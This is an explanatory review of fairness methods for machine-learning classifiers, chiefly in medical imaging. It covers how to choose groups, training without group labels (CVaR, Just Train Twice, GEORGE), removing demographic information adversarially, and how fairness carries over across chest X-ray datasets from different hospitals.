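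Synthetic images may also help with testing, since small groups often have too few real test images for a precise estimate of performance. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) generated test images for minority groups and compared the results with those from a large set of real images. Both sets ranked the groups in the same order by the share of ill patients detected. A correct ranking shows a developer which group needs attention first, but not how many of its patients the classifier will miss.

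## Choosing the groups, and training without group labels

Group DRO, balancing and reweighting all require a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each. The developer has to draw up the list, and a poorly chosen one can make the network perform worse than training on average loss would. Many datasets have no record of group membership, so researchers have developed methods that try to identify the people a network serves poorly without using group labels.

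### Coarse, fine and intersectional groups

Coarse groups can hide the people for whom a network performs worst. Alloula and colleagues cite research on clinical risk models whose performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. Intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes, can reveal errors that are missed when people are grouped by any single attribute, such as the errors for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

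Defining groups by combinations of attributes is difficult because the number of groups multiplies with each attribute. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 groups, or 96 if the developer also divides them by diagnosis. With 10,000 skin images, each of the 48 groups has 208 images on average. A test set with a tenth of the images has about 21 per group, so one error changes a group's measured accuracy by almost 5 points. Real groups are also unequal in size, and some would be empty.

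Finer groups may do little harm, at least in training. Alloula and colleagues split their groups further, both at random and by using more specific categories, and found no significant difference in the results. They suggest finer groups for developers who don't know which attribute is behind the errors. However, their experiments used only a few groups, so they provide little evidence about training with 96.

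### When the wrong groups make matters worse

Alloula and colleagues found that which attributes defined the groups mattered much more than how finely the groups were divided. They trained 306 networks on four datasets. They split each dataset into halves by one attribute and linked the label to another attribute that the network could use as a shortcut, making the link stronger in one half than in the other.

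| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

The shortcut was correct for 95% of one half and 80% of the other. In the test data every combination was equally common, so the shortcut was useless. With average-loss training, accuracy on the X-rays fell from 89.8% on data like the training set to 65.9% on the balanced test set.

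The researchers then applied four methods, including group DRO and sampling every group equally often, with up to 15 ways of forming the groups. The best groupings raised the AUC by more than 0.07 over average-loss training, while the worst lowered it, by 0.14 in one case. Grouping by the second attribute made results worse in 10 of 16 experiments, even though the accuracy gap had appeared between those groups. Random groups usually made results worse too.

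The table gives results for the gap between the two halves, averaged over group DRO and equal sampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse half | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
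| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The slight losses from grouping by the second attribute are within the variation between training runs, so on this measure the grouping didn't help but wasn't clearly harmful. The gains from grouping by the shortcut and the label are much larger. A developer who saw a gap between men and women would probably gain nothing by balancing the data by sex, and would do better to balance it by pacemaker and diagnosis.

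Alloula and colleagues explain this by asking whether reweighting the chosen groups can make the training data resemble the balanced test data. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 X-rays, 500 of each sex. The pacemaker "agrees" with the diagnosis if the patient has both or neither, which is true of 475 images of one sex and 400 of the other. Balancing by sex changes nothing, because the sexes are already equally common. Even if all the weight went to the second sex, the pacemaker would still agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time.

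Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis separates the 875 images in which they agree from the 125 in which they don't. If the four groups then get equal weight, pacemakers are as common among healthy patients as among ill ones, so the pacemaker no longer works as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis. But the second sex supplies 100 of the 125 conflicting images, so among patients with a pacemaker, sex still helps predict the diagnosis. Grouping by all three variables removes this imbalance too.

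They measure what is left over with the KL divergence between the reweighted training data and the balanced test data, choosing the group weights w that make it smallest:

$$\min_w\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{w}_{\text{train}}\,\|\,P_{\text{balanced}}\big).$$

This number is 0.527 both without reweighting and with groups based on the second attribute, 0.113 with groups based on the shortcut and the label, and zero with groups based on all three. It predicted test performance well across the groupings, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. It also explains why training tolerates some mistakes in the group labels. Performance dropped noticeably only when more than 10% of the group labels based on the shortcut and the label were wrong, and it stayed above that of average-loss training.

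The calculation requires knowing what causes the errors and which population the network will be used on, and a hospital rarely knows either. The experiments also covered only spurious correlations. If a group does badly because it is rare or its labels are poor, other groupings may be better. Alloula and colleagues advise studying a model's errors before choosing groups, which is how researchers found that chest drains explained the sex gap in pneumothorax.

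### Why group labels are missing

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gives two reasons why a developer may have no group labels: many services don't ask for sensitive information, and developers may not know beforehand which groups need protection. Cost is a third reason. Labeling online comments by group, for example, requires someone to mark every identity each comment mentions.

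Medical AI has the same problem. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of those studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 also reported results for those groups. For race and ethnicity, 45 studies reported patient numbers and 8 also reported results. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report group results than older ones.

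Overall results can conceal a great deal. Suppose a product detects 84% of cases, and women are 47% of the ill patients. If it missed nobody but women, its detection rate for women would be

$$1-\frac{1-0.84}{0.47}\approx 66\%.$$

For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the rate could be zero.

Training data is often no better documented than the test data in those studies. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) cites a study of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, of which only 17% reported race or ethnicity. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 200 public imaging datasets, in which a third of the images had no age information. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that 44% of the American ones gave no ethnic breakdown of their training data. A hospital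 that trains on data without race labels cannot use group DRO for race.

### Training for the worst-served fraction

One alternative is to protect every group above a certain size, without knowing which groups exist. Training minimises the average loss over the fraction α of people with the highest losses, where the developer chooses α. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

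Suppose ten people have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The average is 0.52. With α = 0.3, the objective is the average of the three highest losses, (0.8 + 1.2 + 1.6)/3 = 1.2.

No group of three or more of these people can have an average loss above 1.2. Three people do worst if they are the three with the highest losses, and adding a fourth can only bring in someone whose loss is no higher. The formal argument writes the objective as a choice of weights:

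$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

In the example, each weight is capped at 1/3. The average loss of a group with m members gives each member a weight of 1/m, which is within the cap when m is at least 3. The maximum is taken over all weightings within the cap, so the group's average cannot exceed it. The average of a smaller group can, as it does for the two people with losses of 1.2 and 1.6, who average 1.4.

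*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the bound is useful when α is close to the size of the smallest group, which the developer has to guess. The bound can be loose even when that guess is right. If the smallest real group has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, its average loss is 0.43, and training for the worst three people concentrates mostly on people outside the group. The method protects every possible group of three, including 119 others whose members may have nothing in common.

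### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had a further reason to worry about small groups. People who get poor results from a service tend to stop using it, and then they no longer supply data for the next version. If N_k is the number of users from group k, e_k is their error rate, and b_k new users join in each period, a simple version of their model is

$$N_k^{\text{next}} = (1-e_k)\,N_k + b_k.$$

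The share of users who leave each period equals the error rate. If group k gains b_k new users per period and has a constant error rate e_k, its size settles at b_k/e_k. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per period, and the service errs on 4% of one and 24% of the other. The first settles at 25,000 users and the second at about 4,170, or 14% of the total. A network retrained on these users would give the second group even less weight, and that group's error rate could rise again.

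The decline can begin even when groups start out equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, average-loss training then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that an equal starting point is unstable whenever a gain for one group harms the others enough, relative to how readily users leave.

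Their remedy also trains for a worst case over unknown groups, but it replaces the cap on each weight with a limit on how far the weighted population may lie from the real one. The measure of distance is the chi-square divergence, which for n people is

$$D_{\chi^2}=n\sum_i q_i^2-1.$$

It is zero when everyone has equal weight. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, a limit of (1/α − 1)² is enough to cover every group. For α = 0.3, the limit is about 5.4.

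In the ten-person example, the worst weighting within this limit puts 77% of the weight on the person with a loss of 1.6 and 23% on the person with 1.2. The weighted loss is 1.51, which is a weaker guarantee for groups of three than CVaR's 1.2, and training depends more heavily on one individual. Hashimoto and colleagues say their bound is tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them. In their text autocomplete test with workers recruited online, users from the minority group were more satisfied with a model trained this way than with one trained to minimize average loss.

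### Training twice, or against an adversary

*Just Train Twice* uses the mistakes of one network to train another:

1. Train a network on the average loss, but stop early, before it can memorise the training data.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Make λ copies of each listed example and one copy of every other.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset, again on the average loss.

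Suppose the first network makes errors on 4% of a majority group of 900 people and 24% of a minority group of 100. The list then has 36 people from the majority and 24 from the minority. With λ = 20, the minority's share of the training data rises from 10% to 26%. Most people on the list are from the majority, so the method gives the minority much less emphasis than balancing the groups would.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On average, it raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over average-loss training, which closed 75% of the gap with group DRO, and it lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It did substantially better than CVaR training, which also emphasises examples with high losses but selects them again in every batch instead of keeping one fixed list.

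All four datasets contain strong spurious correlations. A network whose training stops early tends to have learned little beyond these correlations, so its mistakes are concentrated among people for whom they don't hold. If a group does badly for another reason, the list of mistakes may be less informative.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) replaces the list with a second model, the adversary. The main network tries to minimise the weighted loss, and the adversary sets the weights so as to maximise it:

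$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \sum_i w_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

The adversary must compute each weight from the example's features and label. If older patients with a positive diagnosis have high losses, it can learn to raise the weight of all such patients. A simple adversary cannot easily single out one patient whose data look like everyone else's, which gives some protection against training on isolated errors. For the same reason, it cannot give extra weight to a badly served group if nothing in the patients' records distinguishes them from other patients.

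### Inferring groups from the network's features

Another approach is to reconstruct the missing groups by clustering the network's features. The final layer uses only those features, so if they had exactly the same distribution for two groups of patients with the same diagnosis, its accuracy would be the same for both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ between the groups, and clustering may be able to separate them.

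Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method called GEORGE on this argument. GEORGE first trains a network to minimize average loss and extracts its features for every training example. It then compresses these features to fewer dimensions and clusters the examples separately within each label. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and searches for small clusters that standard algorithms tend to miss. Finally, it trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

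Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. Much of the shortfall came from imprecise clusters. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men, so extra weight on the cluster went mainly to blond women.

When Sohoni and colleagues used features from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. These features gave worse results than the original ones on the other datasets, so a developer without group labels would have trouble telling in advance which features to use.

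On the ISIC skin images, GEORGE brought no clear benefit. The AUC for lesions without a coloured patch went from 0.922 to 0.912, and the overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. However, in 70% of the runs, one of its clusters consisted mostly of benign lesions that doctors had found hard enough to send for biopsy. The dataset's creators had not marked these as a group, and the network's AUC on them was only 0.875. Training cannot always help such cases, because some lesions look like cancer, but a clinic should know that the overall AUC doesn't apply to them.

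### Work from 2026

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered medical images of skin and breasts by appearance. Their method, LHCF, gives these clusters to an existing fairness method in place of demographic groups. For five of the six fairness methods tested, using clusters instead of demographic groups raised the AUC for the worst demographic group and narrowed the gap between demographic groups. With the best method, FairDi, the worst group's AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.869 and the gap narrowed from 0.082 to 0.067. With the sixth, FaMI, the gap widened from 0.095 to 0.106.

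So training with clusters that ignored age, sex and skin type mostly gave better results for groups defined by those attributes than training with the groups themselves. Masroor and colleagues offer a proof that the loss of any demographic group cannot exceed the loss of the worst cluster. The proof assumes that each demographic group is made up of whole clusters, but in HAM10000, one of their two collections of skin images, every cluster mixed the sexes, with between 39% and 70% men. If a cluster contains 50 women with an average loss of 1.5 and 50 men with an average loss of 0.5, the cluster's loss is 1.0, which is well below the women's.

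The clusters differed more in disease than in demographics. No lesion was malignant in one cluster, while 66% were in another. A more likely explanation for the gains is Alloula and colleagues' experimental finding that the groups that differ in accuracy need not be the groups that explain the difference. The gains are small, though, and Masroor and colleagues want to make their clustering more stable so that others can reproduce the results.

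*ProME* divides the training data into just two parts, called environments. For each example, it computes a margin, which measures how much more closely the example's features resemble the average for its own label than the average for the other label. Examples with margins below the median form one environment, and the rest form the other. Training then penalises differences in loss between the environments. Finally, it retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network on balanced data with group labels and keeps the best version.

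Average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same group labels. The earlier figures come from other papers with their own procedures. A controlled comparison raises doubts about how much the inferred environments matter. Computing the margins from the network in training, rather than from a frozen earlier one, gave better environments and raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. That advantage disappeared after both networks had their last layer retrained with group labels, when the frozen version reached 90.6% and the version with better environments 90.3%.

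Kim and colleagues adapted TabPFN, the pretrained network for tabular data, without group labels. TabPFN predicts the answer for a new person by comparing them with labelled examples. It gives each example an attention weight, and the probability of an answer is the total weight of the examples that have it. In a simulation, when the new person came from a small group, examples from that group received only 23% of the weight, compared with 97% for people from large groups.

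The method clusters the examples within each label, as GEORGE does, and runs group DRO on the clusters. It changes only the 8,320 parameters that control how attention is distributed, which are 0.016% of the network. In the simulation, the share of attention that people in small groups gave to their own group rose to 56%. On the five standard datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for GEORGE. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose by 5.6 points. Adjusting the same parameters to minimise average loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3%, so the gain comes from the group DRO objective.

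Some of the gain may have little to do with demographics. The test groups combine an attribute with the correct label, and each cluster contains examples of only one label, so giving a neglected cluster more weight often gives the rarer label more weight. For predicting income in Massachusetts, where the network was already fairly even across groups, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, although it raised worst-group accuracy in Arizona and Michigan.

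### Are hard examples a group or a mistake?

CVaR training, the chi-square method and training twice all assume that people with high losses belong to groups for which the network predicts poorly, but a high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. If the person with a loss of 1.6 in the ten-person example is healthy but a clerk recorded them as ill, CVaR training gives that mistake a third of the total weight, and the chi-square method gives it 77%.

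Training twice has the same weakness. In the earlier example of 900 and 100 people, the first network makes 60 errors. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong but the network's answers stay the same, about 47 people it classifies correctly are counted as errors, and about 3 real errors are missed because they match a wrong label. The list of errors then has 104 people, 45% of whom are there because of a wrong label, and the share who are real minority errors falls from 40% to 22%. With 20 copies of each person on the list, mislabelled examples make up 32% of the second network's training data.

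This is arithmetic rather than an experiment, but experiments described earlier suggest the same. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, a method that looked for difficult examples on its own gave extra weight mainly to mislabelled ones.

*ProME* gives conditions under which difficulty identifies a group. Its model splits an example's features into a part that reflects the true signs, a part that reflects the shortcut, and noise. If the network has learned the shortcut and the noise is small compared with the shortcut's effect, every example for which the shortcut fails has a lower margin than every example for which it works. With more noise, the two sets overlap. Even without overlap, if the shortcut fails for 5% of examples, as in Waterbirds, those examples make up at most 10% of the low-margin half.

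Clustering is less affected by wrong labels, because a mislabelled patient usually resembles other patients and is grouped with them in a large cluster. A whole cluster can still have bad labels, for example if one hospital's reports were hard for a program to read. The surest test is to have experts re-examine a sample of the examples a method has singled out. If most of the labels are right, the developer can look for what these patients have in common. If many are wrong, better labels will help more than giving these examples extra weight in training.

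### Choosing the settings

Every method in this family has settings that determine how strongly it favours difficult examples, such as α in CVaR training and the number of copies in training twice. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. If they measure average accuracy, they will often choose a value that gives difficult examples no extra weight. In training twice, using one copy of each example is ordinary average-loss training, and more copies lowered average accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests. To see the benefit, developers have to measure worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Liu and colleagues call group labels on the validation set essential for their method and related ones.

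Alloula and colleagues tested the method of training twice and found that its success also depended on which groups they used to select the final model.

GEORGE and the TabPFN method avoid this by using their clusters for validation as well. The clusters work, but less well than the true groups. On Waterbirds, GEORGE reached 76.2% when Sohoni and colleagues chose the version of the network by its accuracy on the worst cluster, and 83.8% when they used the true groups. When they added more birds on unusual backgrounds to the validation set, the clusters did almost as well, at 83.3%, because those birds were then common enough to affect the measurement.

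Accuracy on the worst cluster also overstates accuracy on the worst true group. With average-loss training on CelebA, accuracy was 95.7% overall, 56.7% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst true group, blond men. A developer who checked only the clusters would see a serious problem but underestimate its severity.

Collecting group labels for a validation set takes much less work than collecting them for a whole training set, but it still takes a lot of work when some groups are rare. To find 50 members of a group that makes up 1% of patients, a hospital has to ask roughly 5,000 patients, and even 50 members give only a rough estimate of the group's error rate.

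## Removing demographic information, and testing in new places

Reweighting and group DRO change how much each person counts in training. Other methods change the network's representation so that nobody can work out a patient's sex, age or race from it. Researchers hope that a network without this information cannot rely on it, and will therefore make similar errors across groups, even at hospitals where the link between group and disease differs from the training data.

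### A second network that predicts the group

The main network has an encoder, which turns an image into a representation, and a predictor, which turns the representation into a diagnosis. Adversarial removal adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the patient's group from the representation. Training penalises the encoder when the adversary succeeds. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced a method known as DANN, uses the objective

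$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \big[L_{\text{label}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{group}}(\theta,\phi)\big],$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the main network, φ for those of the adversary, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Maximising over φ makes the adversary's loss as small as possible, while the encoder pushes that loss up.

Suppose two groups are equally common, so an adversary that can only guess has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. One encoder has a diagnosis loss of 0.30 but reveals the group, so the adversary's loss is 0.20. A second encoder hides the group completely but has a diagnosis loss of 0.35. With λ = 0.5, the objective is 0.20 for the first encoder and about 0.01 for the second, so minimizing it selects the encoder that hides the group. With λ = 0.05, the values are 0.29 and 0.32, so minimizing it selects the more accurate encoder.

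Both networks can learn in the same pass through the data. To update the encoder, the training program multiplies the gradient of the adversary's loss by −λ, which reverses the direction of the encoder's update but not the adversary's.

DANN's original purpose was to hide which data source an example came from. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the same idea to sensitive attributes.

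Demographic information can remain in an encoder's output even when the adversary fails to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on Twitter messages to judge sentiment or to detect whether a message had mentioned another user. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design as the adversary on its output.

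| Task | Attribute | Recovered after ordinary training | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed only part of the information about race and little of the information about gender and age. On messages not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier recovered race from the sentiment network even more often, at 59.7%. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) reached a similar conclusion using data that included face images. These are old results on small networks, but they explain why later studies use a fresh classifier, rather than the adversary from training, to measure what a representation contains.

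### Overall and label-conditional removal

There are two versions of the goal. Write z for the representation, a for the group and y for the correct label. Overall removal requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. Label-conditional removal requires this only among people with the same label:

$$p(z\mid a)=p(z)\ \ \text{(overall)},\qquad p(z\mid y,a)=p(z\mid y)\ \ \text{(label-conditional)}.$$

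The difference matters whenever a disease is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 20% of one group and 10% of another. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares, but overall removal makes this impossible, because the predictor receives the same mix of representations from both groups and so flags the same share of each. If it flags 15% of each, it misses at least a quarter of the ill people in the first group (5% of the group) and raises false alarms for at least 5% of the second group. These minimum error rates add up to 10%, which is the difference in prevalence. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that the sum can never be smaller than that difference.

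Label-conditional removal allows a perfect classifier but leaves some information about the group in place. If the two groups are the same size and the disease is twice as common in the first, an ill person has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the first group, so any representation that reveals the disease also reveals something about the group. Label-conditional removal equalises the distribution of scores across groups among ill people, and separately among healthy people, so both groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate at any shared threshold.

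### The argument for removal

The case for removal starts from two discoveries about chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can learn to recognise a patient's race from an X-ray when doctors cannot, and Glocker and colleagues found that even networks trained only to detect disease have representations that differ between groups. The argument then has four premises:

1. Networks trained to diagnose disease encode group membership.
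2. A network that encodes group membership can use it, for example by exploiting a correlation between group and disease in the training data.
3. Using it is unfair, because patients with similar bodies get different predictions, and it is unreliable where the correlation is different.
4. A network whose representation does not encode group membership cannot use it.

Petersen and colleagues accept the first premise, with the qualification that "encodes" may mean only "correlates with". A representation that contains only signs of disease will still correlate with sex if the disease does. They also accept that networks can use the information, but point out that many may not use it, so finding it in a representation does not establish a fairness violation.

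They deny that the third premise holds in general. A classifier that predicted breast cancer equally often in men and women would be useless. Differences can also matter among people with the same diagnosis. If breast tissue hides part of the lung, a network should be less confident about the affected patients, and both versions of removal would erase that difference in confidence.

Their reply to the fourth premise is the least obvious. For example, ill patients in one group might have severities of 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers, while those in another group have 2, 3 and 4. To give both groups the same distribution of representations and keep the patients in order of severity, the encoder has to represent severity 2 in the second group as it represents severity 1 in the first. Equally ill patients then get different risk scores because of their group. The final layers no longer have access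 to group membership, but the encoder has used it to make the distributions match.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fairness. It is not necessary because a developer can equalise error rates without making whole distributions of risk scores match. It is not sufficient because the encoder can still treat groups unequally, and because a network that is invariant on one dataset may encode group membership again on another hospital's images.

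They add that encoding can be useful. A network might learn a continuous measure of the physical differences that matter for a diagnosis, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than fixed categories do, but they call this an idealised picture. They concede that a mild penalty on unnecessary encoding may help, and that invariant representations can be useful when a new hospital has images but no diagnoses. For groups with poor results, though, they would first try balanced average-loss training, collecting more data and checking the labels.

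I find this persuasive against strict invariance as a definition of fairness.

 It leaves open the practical question of whether penalising the encoding of group membership makes a network's errors more even at a new hospital.

### When hiding the group can help

Suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones at the training hospital, and the two age groups are the same size. A patient's X-ray shows signs that are six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The correct probability of disease is 72% if the patient is older and 40% if the patient is younger. A network that cannot tell the patient's age would give 60% in both cases.

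At a second hospital the disease affects 20% of both groups, so 60% is correct for everyone. The network that uses age still gives 72% and 40%. With a threshold of 50%, it flags older patients but misses younger ones whose X-rays show the same signs. The network without age does better here, but it was less accurate at the first hospital.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, formally prove the first half of this example. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that average-loss training would have kept, and harmless if what remains predicts the label as well as the full image does. Average-loss training keeps group information only if it helps predict the label in the training data, while removal is harmless only if the same information does not help in the test data. Removal therefore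 cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The proof assumes that average-loss training keeps exactly the relevant information, as it might with unlimited data, so it does not rule out small gains in practice.

Their experiments found no worthwhile benefit from removing demographic information. They compared average-loss training with two kinds of removal over 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. In all eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the main adversarial method left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups on test data similar to the training data.

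They then damaged one group's training data by dropping examples, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on undamaged data. Removing demographic information raised the damaged group's accuracy when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognise from them. It helped little when examples were dropped or labels were changed. Where the group was hard to recognise, it lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that indicated the group were also features of the disease.

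The hospital example involves a difference in disease prevalence, which is one of the cases where removing demographic information helped little. This is probably because, when a disease is more common in one group, its signs also reveal the group, so the adversary penalises the encoder for keeping them. A real adversary cannot remove age without affecting other information, although the example assumes it can.

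### Chest X-rays from six collections

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) tests the removal of demographic information under real differences between hospitals, using six chest X-ray datasets that vary greatly in their patients and diseases. It first appeared as a preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), and shares several authors with *Change is Hard*.

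| Collection | Place | Images | Fluid around the lungs | Pneumothorax | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 5.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 7.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

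Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods and twelve settings of each method, with three repeats. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and to recognise X-rays with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The methods were average-loss training, balanced sampling, group DRO, DANN, a label-conditional version of DANN, and averaging the network's parameters over the course of training.

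The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often models missed illness. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong. The comparisons were between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, Black and white patients, women and men, and Black women and white men.

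With average-loss training, gaps between age groups reached 30 points. To measure how much demographic information each network encoded, the researchers froze its representation and trained a simple classifier to predict the attribute from it. Networks that encoded more of this information had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

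One would expect these correlations if networks used demographic shortcuts, but they do not prove it, because a setting such as the strength of the weight penalty could change both quantities. Differences in prevalence explain only part of the gaps, since significant gaps remained after the researchers balanced the test set by age, race and disease.

Results were mixed for other kinds of image. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the false negative rate differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by 3 points between the sexes. On skin images the gaps were under 2 points, which left little for any method to correct.

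### Closing the gap at the training hospital

Several methods worked well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Models trained to minimize average loss missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some models trained with group DRO or DANN closed this gap with a similar overall AUC. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used the worst group's AUC instead.

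This is compatible with the proof that removal cannot help on data like the training data, because Jones and colleagues look at accuracy in each group, while Yang and colleagues look at the difference in missed cases between groups. A method can close that difference by raising one group's scores relative to another's, without ranking any group's X-rays more accurately.

As expected, this change in scores affected calibration. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex combined with race. This fits the known conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The fairer models also had lower F1 scores.

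### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues next tested the MIMIC-CXR models on the other five collections. Tests of this kind, including those of deepfake detectors and medical foundation models, use data from new places but cover the same demographic groups as the training data, such as men and women or younger and older adults. They don't measure how well a model works for groups absent from the training data.

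Models with a high AUC in Boston tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. Among the 16 pairs of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five, and positive but below 0.5 in another three. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked elsewhere too. For pneumothorax, with sex and race combined as the attribute, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

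To see why, Yang and colleagues split the gap in a new place into parts. If E_g is the error rate of group g, then

$$\underbrace{E_1^{\text{new}}-E_2^{\text{new}}}_{\text{gap in the new place}}=\underbrace{E_1^{\text{old}}-E_2^{\text{old}}}_{\text{gap in the old place}}+\underbrace{(E_1^{\text{new}}-E_1^{\text{old}})}_{\text{change for group 1}}-\underbrace{(E_2^{\text{new}}-E_2^{\text{old}})}_{\text{change for group 2}}.$$

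Their example is a model trained in the other direction, on CheXpert, to recognise X-rays with no finding. On CheXpert, the rate at which it wrongly cleared ill patients differed by about 0.1 points between the sexes, which was not significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points, almost all of it due to the change of dataset. A method that only closed the gap on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because that gap was already close to zero.

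The identity holds for any model and does not explain why women were affected more, but a developer can use it to decide what to investigate. Yang and colleagues found that unequal effects of the move made up a significant part of the gap across all the tasks and attributes they examined.

### Choosing a model for a hospital nobody has tested

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, considering only models whose AUC was within 5% of the best average-loss model's. They scored each rule by how much the chosen model's gap in the new place exceeded that of the fairest available model, averaged over 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. Two rules that chose the model encoding the least about the attribute left smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.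 Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap in new places.

The example of the two hospitals suggests an explanation. A network that can recognise a patient's age can adjust its predictions to how age and disease are related in Boston. This may even equalise error rates there by offsetting some other weakness. In Alicante or Hanoi the relationship is different, so the same adjustment creates a gap in error rates. A network that encodes little about age is less able to make such adjustments, so less can go wrong when it is used elsewhere. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not isolate the mechanism.

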